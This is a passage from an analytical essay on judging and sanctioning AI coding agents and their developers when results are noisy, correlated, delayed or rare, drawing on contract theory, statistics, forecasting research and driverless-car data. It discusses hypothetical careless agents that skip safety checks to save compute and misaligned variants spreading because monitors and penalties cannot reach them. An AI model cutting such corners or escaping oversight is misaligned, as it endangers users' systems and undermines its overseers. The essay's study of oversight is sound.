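*n* = [(1.645√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 1.282√(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*p* − *q*)]².

If the careless agent succeeds on 89% of tasks instead of 80%, the company needs about 8,000 tasks. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap ten times smaller would alone multiply it by 100. The careless agent's results also vary less at 89% than at 80%, which brings the factor down to about 80. Velasevic and colleagues use data from a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%. By the formula, a customer would need about 170 tasks to tell which of them a provider was using.

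With a fixed number of tasks, the company can punish fewer careful agents only by missing more careless ones. These are the exact probabilities for 100 tasks in the original example:

| Failures that trigger punishment | Careful agents punished | Careless agents caught |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or more | 20% | 97% |
| 15 or more | 7% | 92% |
| 16 or more | 4% | 87% |
| 20 or more | 0.2% | 54% |

No other rule based on the same results would avoid this trade-off. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a cutoff on the likelihood ratio catches at least as many careless agents as any other rule with the same rate of false punishment. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes the link between this lemma and the best contracts for a worker with two options.

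The right cutoff also depends on how common carelessness is. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 agents are careless and the company punishes at 16 failures. It will catch about 44 of the careless agents, but it will also punish about 38 of the 950 careful ones, so nearly half of the agents it punishes will have been careful. If careless agents are rare, or careful ones are hard to replace, the company should tolerate more failures before it acts.

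A company that checks the record after every task and punishes at the first bad stretch will punish far more than 5% of careful agents, since every agent has a bad stretch eventually. Velasevic and colleagues solve this with a running likelihood ratio. In the example, the company would start a score at 1, double it after each failure and multiply it by 8/9 after each success. By Ville's inequality, a careful agent's score has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, no matter how often the company checks. A careless agent's score would pass 20 after roughly 70 tasks on average.

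Velasevic and colleagues also calculate how much a provider must stand to lose to be deterred from carelessness. This is the amount it would save by being careless, divided by the largest gap any rule can achieve between the share of careless providers it catches and the share of careful ones it punishes. On a single task, the best rule catches 20% of careless providers and punishes 10% of careful ones, so the provider must stand to lose ten times what it saves. Over a fixed run of 100 tasks, the best rule punishes at 15 or more failures. The gap is then about 85 percentage points, so the provider must stand to lose only about 1.2 times its total saving. The same gap, *q* − *f*, limits how well sanctions work in Mohseni's model once monitors can make mistakes.

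Simple payment schemes can fail if customers are free to leave. Suppose a customer pays for each success and leaves after the first one. The provider gets one payment whichever model it uses. Opus cost over three times as much to run as Sonnet in the benchmark data, so the provider does better with Sonnet. If the customer pays only for a perfect record and leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and has no reason to use the better model. The contract Velasevic and colleagues propose works no matter when the customer leaves, though they assume customers have enough bargaining power to impose it.

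### Copies that make the same mistakes

A human employee might take years to complete 8,000 comparable tasks. Many copies of an AI model could complete them in a day, and because the copies are identical, the company can pool their results. It couldn't pool the results of 80 employees in the same way, since some might be careful and others careless. Frequent retraining reduces this advantage, because results from an old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Cursor's coding model, for example, can change every five hours.

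Many runs also contain less information than their number suggests if they go wrong together. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, then *n* runs are worth only

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. A correlation of just 0.01 between all runs would cap the effective sample at 100. To separate success rates of 90% and 89%, the correlation would have to be below about 1 in 8,000.

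Experiments have found correlations far above these levels, although they mostly concern judgments and estimates rather than code. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers classify how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models like them could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a correlation of about 0.52, which made them equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

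Having the same model rate an item again helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised this figure from 1.116 to 1.123.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two sources of error in rough numerical estimates. Random variation between runs was almost uncorrelated, so more runs would average it out. But different models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or between 0.6 and 0.7 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. More runs would not reduce these average errors.

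So it matters whether a company's large sample comes from many tasks or from many runs of a few tasks. Suppose it gives a coding agent 100 tasks and runs each ten times. If repeated runs were as correlated as the repeated ratings (0.50 to 0.93), those 1,000 runs would provide only as much information as about 110 to 180 different tasks. The company would learn much more from 1,000 different tasks, preferably from different codebases and weeks, so that one outage or unusual project could not affect all of them.

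### Comparing systems with one another

Another way to deal with shared luck is relative performance evaluation, which compares systems that experienced the same luck. Suppose system *i* has the result

*x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + η + εᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is its conduct, η is luck that affects every system and εᵢ is luck of its own. If the principal subtracts the average result of *m* other systems, η disappears. Some noise from those systems comes in instead, and its variance is that of ε divided by *m*. The comparison is therefore less noisy than the raw result whenever the variance of the shared luck is larger than that.

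Correlated errors make it easier to compare two agents. If both work on the same tasks, the hard tasks lower both scores, so the difference between the scores varies less. With a correlation of 0.4 and similar success rates, the company needs about 40% fewer tasks for the comparison than if it gave each agent a separate set.

But the subtraction also removes any fault that every system has. If all of a company's coding agents rely on the same insecure library, they may have equally bad results and none will stand out. Kohli's nine models would all look normal on the 51 pairs they all got wrong. Peas that sanction nodules by comparison have a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture, so a company can't count on better models to differ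 more in their faults. It can reduce the danger by including a reference less likely to share the fault, such as human programmers working on a sample of the same tasks, and by keeping some absolute standard.

Holmström warns that comparing workers who work together can discourage cooperation or lead them to collude. Removing all shared luck from an evaluation can also be a mistake. If an oil company's directors remove all effects of oil price changes from an executive's pay, the executive has less reason to consider the price when deciding what to invest in.

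### How people respond to luck

People often fail to filter out luck even when they could. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, studied executive pay at 50 of the largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. These companies' profits depended heavily on the price of crude oil, which no single American executive could control. A 1% rise in shareholder wealth went with a 0.38% rise in the chief executive's pay. When the rise in wealth came from the oil price, pay still rose by 0.35%. Bertrand and Mullainathan found the same pattern across a much larger group of companies when they used exchange rates or average industry performance to measure luck.

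They suspect that many executives in effect set their own pay. Each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by between 23% and 33%, which supports this explanation. Still, some pay for luck could be sensible, for example if other firms will pay more for an oil executive when oil prices are high.

Earlier data on oil companies contained hints that executives' pay rises more with good luck than it falls with bad luck, and many economists came to accept this. In *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020) tested the claim in more than 200 ways and found no such asymmetry, so executives seem to lose about as much pay from bad luck as they gain from good luck.

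The evidence on dismissals is more divided. In *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) studied 3,365 changes of chief executive and found that boards were more likely to dismiss executives when the whole industry had done badly. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of a forced departure. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) reports that boards dismiss executives more often after barely negative returns than after barely positive ones, though such a small difference in returns reveals almost nothing about the executive. But the same blog's *Luck and CEO Turnover* describes evidence that boards fully account for industry performance, and rejects the idea that they widely blame executives for bad luck.

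Researchers can control what the judge knows in an experiment, but not in company data. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the probabilities the decision-maker knew. In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life expectancy but had an 8% chance of killing him. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, they rated the decision with the good outcome higher 44% of the time and the one with the bad outcome higher 9% of the time. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 participants and again found outcome bias.

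Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad outcome as evidence of a bad decision. They consider it a mistake when the judge already knows everything relevant, because the outcome then adds no information about the decision. An engineer who cannot follow a coding agent's work therefore has good reason to take a later failure into account, while one who has thoroughly checked the agent's decision and knows the odds should not change their verdict because the change failed.

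### Careful systems that have bad luck

Any rule based on noisy results will sometimes punish a careful system. When the rule is used to select which system gets the work, the harm depends on the replacement. If a company takes tasks away from a careful coding agent after an unlucky month and gives them to an equally careful one, it loses very little. If the replacement is worse, the mistake is wasteful. The mistake is harder to call unfair to the agent, since nobody knows whether software has interests that losing tasks could harm. The agent's developer can have a stronger complaint, because it loses revenue over a failure it did nothing to cause.

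Mistakes under selection are also easier to correct if the sanction is mild. An agent that loses half its tasks can still build a better record with the rest. Once a company retires an agent, it gets no new results that could show the decision was wrong, whereas a careless agent that escapes punishment keeps producing evidence of its carelessness. This is a reason to cut an agent's workload gradually as evidence accumulates and to demand much stronger evidence before retiring it.

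In Holmström's model, the threat of a penalty makes the worker take care, and the principal knows it. Every penalty therefore falls on a careful worker who was unlucky. The principal still has to impose it, because a worker who expected forgiveness would stop taking care. These penalties are sanctions even in Weyl and colleagues' narrow sense, since the principal gains nothing from imposing them at the time.

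Whether undeserved penalties are unfair depends largely on what the worker agreed to. In the model, the worker knows the terms in advance, and average pay is high enough to make up for the risk of such penalties. An AI provider that signs such a contract has little reason to complain if it is penalized through bad luck, but it would have good reason if the customer invented the penalty afterwards. A contract can also give the provider more protection, but in the calculations by Velasevic and colleagues, the customer has to promise a larger payment to reduce the chance that an honest provider goes unpaid.

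This defence works only if somebody responds to the threat. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* cites experiments in which language models changed their behaviour in response to contracts, but the experiments on punishment in simulated towns and common-pool games found little sign of deterrence. A provider that chooses which model to run can anticipate a penalty. But if the penalty affects only a model that doesn't anticipate it, punishing bad luck deters nobody, and the company has given up a good system by mistake.

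## Results that arrive late

A large sample helps only if its results arrive in time to act on them. A software company can count an agent's reverts within weeks, but it may need 18 months to find out whether the agent's code is hard to maintain. In that time the company may replace the agent, lose track of which decisions caused which problems, and build a lot more software on that code.

### What delay costs

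Suppose companies replace half of their deployed models every six months. When the result arrives after eighteen months, only one model in eight would still be in service. If companies replaced half every three months, only one in 64 would be. In general, the share left after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the number of months it takes to replace half of the models.

Six months is an assumption, but developers release models often enough to make it plausible. He and colleagues list three releases by Anthropic during their study: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company they studied also stopped using the coding tool Cursor that February, a year after its records of Cursor use begin. However, a new release doesn't immediately remove the old model, and the company's engineers adopted each new model some time after its release.

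Turnover weakens any sanction that can reach only models still in service. In the earlier example from Mohseni's model, aligned variants leave a fifth of their resources to people, and a caught variant loses half of what it has. Suppose the penalty reaches only one caught variant in eight, while the rest go unpunished and pass their conduct on to successors. Even if monitors catch every misaligned variant, those variants then lose only about 6% on average. That is less than the 20% an aligned variant gives up, so misaligned variants spread no matter how good detection is.

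A late result is also harder to trace to one decision, because more has happened in the meantime. He et al. tested whether developers who used AI increased their output more than their colleagues did after each of three model releases. They found no clear gain but could not rule one out. The company's records didn't show which model each developer used, and developers were using AI more every month. The company could hardly have rewarded or punished one of those models for its effect on output.

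A similar problem arises within a single long task. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) trained models on extremely hard mathematics problems. Rewarding only the final result produced no progress, because the reward did not show which steps had helped. Rewarding progress on segments of the solution did improve the models, but this method needed a reference solution for each problem, which a company waiting to see how a codebase ages does not have.

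Harm accumulates while the results are pending. An agent that merges 200 changes a month will have merged 3,600 before the first 18-month result comes in. The total would be higher at a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where the number of pull requests roughly tripled in about a year. Starting each new agent on a few small tasks helps less when results are slow than when they are quick, because most agents would be obsolete before an 18-month trial ended.

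### What a late sanction can still reach

If the model has been replaced by the time the results arrive, the company can still sanction its successor. This selects against the fault only if the successor inherited it, which is likely if the developer made small changes to the same model and less likely if it trained a new one from scratch. If the developer has already fixed the fault, the sanction penalizes a good system. The threat would deter the original model only if that model anticipated the penalty and cared what happened to its successor, and today's models show little response even to penalties on themselves.

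A training method can stay in use longer than many models, so results that arrive too late for one model may still help developers decide whether to keep the method that produced it. They can drop methods whose models turned out badly and keep the others. Selecting among methods is slower than selecting among models and gives developers far fewer cases to learn from, since a single method may shape the behaviour of thousands of copies. Any deterrence has to work through the people who choose the method, because the method itself can't anticipate sanctions.

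Developers usually outlive their models and can anticipate a penalty, so delay alone does little to weaken the deterrent. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a penalty due in 18 months costs about 87% as much as the same penalty today. The deterrent is much weaker if the developer may be bankrupt by then, or if the managers who chose the model expect to have left. Sanctions on developers can also preserve the selection effect, as long as customers remember bad results and switch to other developers.

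A deposit avoids some of these problems. The customer holds back part of the payment until the late results are in, much as people who commission a building often keep back some of the builder's fee until defects have had time to appear. The money is there even if the model has been retired or the developer has failed. Velasevic and colleagues' condition for deterrence then needs only an allowance for the delay. A deposit *D* deters a provider that would save *s* by being careless when

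δ · *D* · (*q* − *f*) ≥ *s*,

where *q* and *f* are the chances that a careless and a careful provider lose the deposit, and δ is the present value of one unit of money paid when the results arrive. For the earlier test on 100 tasks, *q* − *f* was about 0.85. With δ at 0.87, the deposit has to be about 1.4 times the total saving, compared with 1.2 times if results were immediate.

The larger cost is the money tied up. A customer that holds back 20% of every monthly fee for 18 months ends up holding 3.6 months' worth of fees. A rich developer can afford this more easily than a small one, so deposits partly select for wealth instead of good work. A customer that keeps a forfeited deposit also profits from a bad result, so somebody else should hold the money and decide whether the result was bad. Like other sanctions on developers, a deposit deters the developer rather than the model.

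### Using an early measure instead

The company doesn't have to wait if an early measurement predicts the late result well enough. Statisticians call such a measurement a surrogate. Cancer researchers, for example, may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a surrogate. Let *A* be the treatment (here, which agent did the work), *S* the early measure, *Y* the late result, and *X* what was known beforehand, such as the type of task. The criterion is

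P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *S*, *X*).

Once the company knows *S* and *X*, learning which agent wrote the code must not change its prediction of *Y*. For this to hold, the agent must affect the late result only through the early measure.

A single early measure rarely captures everything that matters later, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several. Researchers first use older records, which contain both the early measures and the late result, to estimate the late result expected from each combination of early measures. They then run a new experiment, collect only the early measures, and use these estimates in place of each case's unknown late result. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the experiment's two groups.

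A company could use early reverts to predict how much repair two coding agents' changes will need. Suppose its records show that a change reverted within a month needs five hours of repairs over 18 months, and any other change needs one hour. Engineers revert 10% of agent A's changes and 5% of agent B's. The predicted repair time is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 hours per change for A and 1.2 hours for B, so the company gives B more work. But suppose B writes tangled code that works at first, and its unreverted changes need two hours each. B's true average is then 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.15 hours, and the company has rewarded the worse agent. The prediction failed because B's tangled code added repair time without raising its revert rate.

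*The Surrogate Index* needs the same assumption as Prentice's criterion, applied to all the early measures together. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out two further assumptions. First, no hidden factor may influence both who gets which treatment and the outcome, which the company can ensure by assigning tasks to agents at random. Second, the relation between early and late results must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment, which is hard to guarantee when the records describe human programmers and the experiment compares AI agents.

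Random assignment doesn't remove every hidden cause. Well-run teams may have both fewer reverts and lower repair costs, so old records can make a low revert rate look more valuable than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this kind of bias can reverse the conclusion, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For example, a product change might raise users' engagement in the short run but drive more of them away in the long run.

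The method worked well when Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California whose participants had been followed for nine years. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full data. The estimate can be more precise because it leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the training.

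*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a test with the same 18-month delay as the coding example. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index, which uses early data to predict later revenue, were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue a company earned over 18 months. But a policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy. So the early data were useful mainly once the researchers had worked out what they implied for later revenue. Companies often skip that step. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), some practitioners use "surrogate index" for any estimate built from short-run effects, including the effect after about a week multiplied by a conversion factor.

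The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed how badly a plausible surrogate measure can fail. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so many doctors expected drugs that suppressed the irregular beats to save lives. Researchers first gave patients the drugs to see whether they suppressed those beats. About three quarters responded, and only those patients then received either a drug or a placebo, so the drugs had already succeeded by the early measure in everyone being compared.

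NEJM Journal Watch reports final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should not give either drug to patients like these, even though the drugs may suppress irregular beats at first. The drugs affected survival through something other than the irregular beats doctors were measuring. A rule that rewarded drugs for suppressing those beats would have favoured these two, even though they more than doubled the death rate, which only the long trial revealed.

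### What early measures would have rewarded in software

The same worry applies, in a milder form, to the company that He and colleagues studied. Its output doubled, but the share of reverts did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after an AI-written change. A sanction tied to either measure would have punished nobody, even if problems that take longer to appear were building up.

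Growth can also hide a late problem. He and his colleagues note that rising volume dilutes the share of reverts. A revert this month undoes a change from an earlier month, when there were fewer changes, but the company divides it by this month's larger total. Tripling in volume over 13 months means growing about 9% a month. At that rate, if engineers always reverted 5% of changes six months later, the measured share would be only about 3%. The company could avoid this by tracking each month's changes separately and counting those that engineers eventually reverted.

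The relation between reverts and quality may have changed. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, so fewer people were reading the code closely enough to notice a fault. If the company had used 2024 records to predict repair costs from revert rates, it would have relied on a relation that may have held only while humans read most of the code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further, through to published releases. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all the tools studied, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects, and published 30% more releases. An agent paid per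 commit would therefore have earned more than twice as much per release as before.

A fixed conversion factor from commits to releases would not have solved this, because it would have failed for the new generation of tools, which is when a company would want to use it. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, or about 0.28% more releases for each 1% more commits. A company using that ratio would have predicted a 50% rise in releases from the full set of tools, but the actual rise was 30%.

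Companies that rewarded releases instead would be measuring something closer to what they want, but they would learn less about the agent. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review and launch the software, and their estimates suggest that human effort and AI output are poor substitutes for each other. An agent can write excellent code and still produce few extra releases if nobody has time to review it. Judging the agent by releases would then punish it for a shortage of reviewers.

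Releases are also an intermediate outcome. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell from their data whether many of the extra apps were poor or users take longer than three months to find the good ones. A sanction for low early use would make sense only if the apps were poor.

### Training on forecasts that have come true or failed

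Delay is less of a problem in forecasting. A language model can estimate the probability that a court will rule a certain way, and researchers can score the estimate once the court rules. The outcome is usually clear, and the model cannot influence it. Researchers can also avoid the wait by asking about events that have already happened, but only after the model's training data ended. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) presents this as the practical solution, since waiting for events would make training too slow.

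The usual reward is based on the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is π, the expected score is π(1 − *p*)² + (1 − π)*p*², which is lowest when *p* = π. A model therefore does best on average by giving its honest estimate, even though each outcome is partly luck.

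In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 10,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 that a language model had generated. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven runs scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 (lower is better). Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so traders were still clearly better than both models.

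The training was unstable at first. One standard step in the algorithm rescales the rewards for each question, which shrinks the large penalties for confident mistakes. With that step, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were in those ranges. Several later projects also left the step out. Here developers did use results to choose among training methods, and they applied the lesson to models built after the first results came in.

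Those later projects found similar gains. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, improved a model's Brier score on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus from 0.247 to 0.179, which beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. A separate model decided how each event had turned out without seeing the forecasts, so its errors added noise that the forecaster could not exploit. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that an open model started below all of the best general models on a test and matched them after training on about 10,000 questions.

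The most recent result is weaker than it sounds. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for its own evidence and report that it finished ahead of every leading model they tested. It scored 0.254, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, slightly better than either, and market prices scored 0.189. The questions were hard, since the researchers had removed those on which traders were nearly certain. Training did make the model's stated confidence more accurate, and it answered almost every question instead of 79% of them.

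Yes-or-no questions also give a noisy signal. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model can answer them correctly through bad reasoning about half the time, and training then reinforces that reasoning. They instead used questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, where lucky guesses are much rarer.

Even a short delay can lose data when researchers train models on live events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects forecasts each evening, looks up the outcomes the next evening, and then updates the model. The models improved over eight days of training, but the system discarded about 36% of questions because their outcomes weren't available after one day. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

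Discarding late results can bias the ones that remain. Turtel and colleagues noticed this in 2025 with questions of the form "Will this happen before June?" Such a question can resolve to yes at any time but can't resolve to no until June, so the ones that resolve early are mostly yeses. They therefore kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. The same bias can make a new coding agent look worse than it is, because a crash is visible immediately, while confirming that code doesn't crash takes time. A company that counts only the results it has so far would judge new agents too harshly unless it compared them with how older agents were doing at the same age.

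Rankings of forecasters also rely on surrogates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that a system needs 50 days to enter the main ranking but only about ten to enter a preliminary one. In July 2026, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on the preliminary ranking, while the main ranking supported only rough parity. The institute's checks suggest that early scores are stable. But the preliminary ranking covers only questions generated from data series, where AI may have an advantage, and omits questions from prediction markets, which often need judgment about unusual events. The human forecasts also date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline.

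Most of these forecasts resolved within days or weeks, and the longest in Afifi and colleagues' data took 90 days. Using past events would allow longer delays, but only for forecasts. Evaluators can score any number of forecasts against the same past event, because none of the forecasts affected it. A company can't use its records to score a new coding agent this way. The records show how its programmers' code held up after 18 months, but not how the agent's code would have done in its place.

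## Harms too rare to count

Some harms may never show up in a company's records. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database once in every 10,000 tasks. It will probably complete thousands of tasks before it deletes one, and until then the company will have no reason to punish it.

### What a clean record rules out

If an agent has a probability *p* of failing on each task, and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians look for the *p* that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

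(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*. The company therefore needs about 30,000 clean tasks to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. If the agent fails once, the company needs about 47,000 tasks in total.

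The agent in the example has a 37% chance of a clean record after 10,000 tasks. If it is also 5% cheaper than competing agents because it skips a safety check, a company that judges agents by their results will probably give it more work until it causes its first disaster.

Many copies of an agent could get through 30,000 tasks quickly, but keeping everything else the same is harder. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that this kind of inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Each retraining therefore restarts the count, unless the company has other grounds for thinking the new version is as safe as the old one. Safety on routine tasks is also weak evidence of safety on unusual ones. An agent that has safely made 30,000 small edits could still delete a database the first time somebody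 asks it to move one.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

Driving offers better data than most uses of AI, because human drivers provide a benchmark and American regulators require companies to report crashes. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

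That is the easiest case, since it assumes no deaths. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before launch.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since built up its mileage by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it reports.

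| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large, and research from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a group funded by insurers, provides independent support. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers using crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Other companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so the researchers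 could not calculate their crash rates, and a regulator that wanted to sanction the company with the worst rate could not identify it.

Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough to judge deaths separately. Its mileage is close to the 275 million in the 2016 calculation, but that figure applies only to a record without deaths. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car struck him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Reyes Law, a law firm that has gone through the federal crash reports, lists earlier fatal crashes in Tempe and San Francisco and notes that such reports do not establish fault. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from far below the national death rate to about twice that rate, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars reduced deaths by 80%, it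 would need roughly 580 million miles for a good chance of proving any reduction.

Results for single cities can also mislead. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's having none is strong evidence of safety. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, so drivers no safer than average would have none about 15% of the time.

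Crash counts also become a worse measure of Waymo's driving once other people cause most of its crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. A penalty for every serious crash would mainly punish Waymo for other drivers' mistakes.

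Mileage is also weak evidence about failures that affect the whole fleet at once. Kalra and Paddock mention crashes caused by cyberattacks. A faulty software update could similarly endanger thousands of cars on the same day. The relevant number of trials for these risks is the number of updates or attempted attacks, which is far smaller than the number of miles.

### Rare but enormous penalties

The principal can still threaten a huge penalty for a harm that is too rare to count. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker pointed out that a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A government could therefore save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more.

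In the 1970s, another economist, James Mirrlees, took this further by showing that a principal who sees only a noisy result may be able to do almost as well as one who sees the conduct, by punishing only extremely bad results, and those extremely harshly. Suppose a careful worker's results follow a normal distribution around 0 and a careless worker's follow one around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1.

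| Punish results below | Careful workers punished | Careless workers punished | Penalty needed, as a multiple of what carelessness saves | Average cost to a careful worker, as a share of that saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 6% |
| −5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 32,000 | 0.9% |

The lower cutoff requires a much larger penalty, but careful workers receive it so rarely that they lose less on average. If the principal keeps lowering the cutoff and raising the penalty, careful workers' average loss approaches zero.

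This works only if extremely bad results are overwhelming evidence of carelessness, and a disaster that either happens or doesn't may not be. If carelessness makes a disaster ten times as likely, a larger penalty doesn't change that ratio. Even with a penalty just large enough to deter carelessness, a careful worker would still lose, on average, a ninth of what carelessness saves.

### Too little to lose

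The larger difficulty is that the offender may be unable to pay. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in a 1986 paper. A party is judgment-proof if the harm it can cause exceeds what it can lose, so no available penalty is large enough.

An AI system is an extreme case because it owns nothing, so the most a company can take away is its future work. Suppose a coding agent saves a minute of computing on each task by skipping a check, and this raises the chance that it deletes a database from zero to one in 10,000. To deter it, the company would have to threaten a loss worth at least 10,000 minutes of computing. But if the agent has 2,000 tasks left before it is replaced, and it values each as much as two minutes of computing, retirement would take away only the equivalent of 4,000 minutes. The threat weakens as the replacement date approaches, and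 it doesn't deter an agent that doesn't anticipate retirement.

A company has more to lose, but perhaps not enough. Suppose a developer can save $1 million a year by cutting back on safety work, and this raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The expected harm rises by $9 million a year, so the work is well worth doing. To make the developer do it, the penalty after a disaster has to be at least

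$1 million / (0.001 − 0.0001) ≈ $1.1 billion.

A developer worth $200 million cannot lose that much. Cutting back on safety work costs it only $180,000 a year in expected penalties, less than it saves. A developer worth $2 billion would do the safety work. But a penalty can deter fewer companies as the harm becomes rarer and larger. If the disaster were 100 times less likely and 100 times more harmful, the expected harm would be the same, but the developer would need to have about $111 billion to lose for the penalty to deter it.

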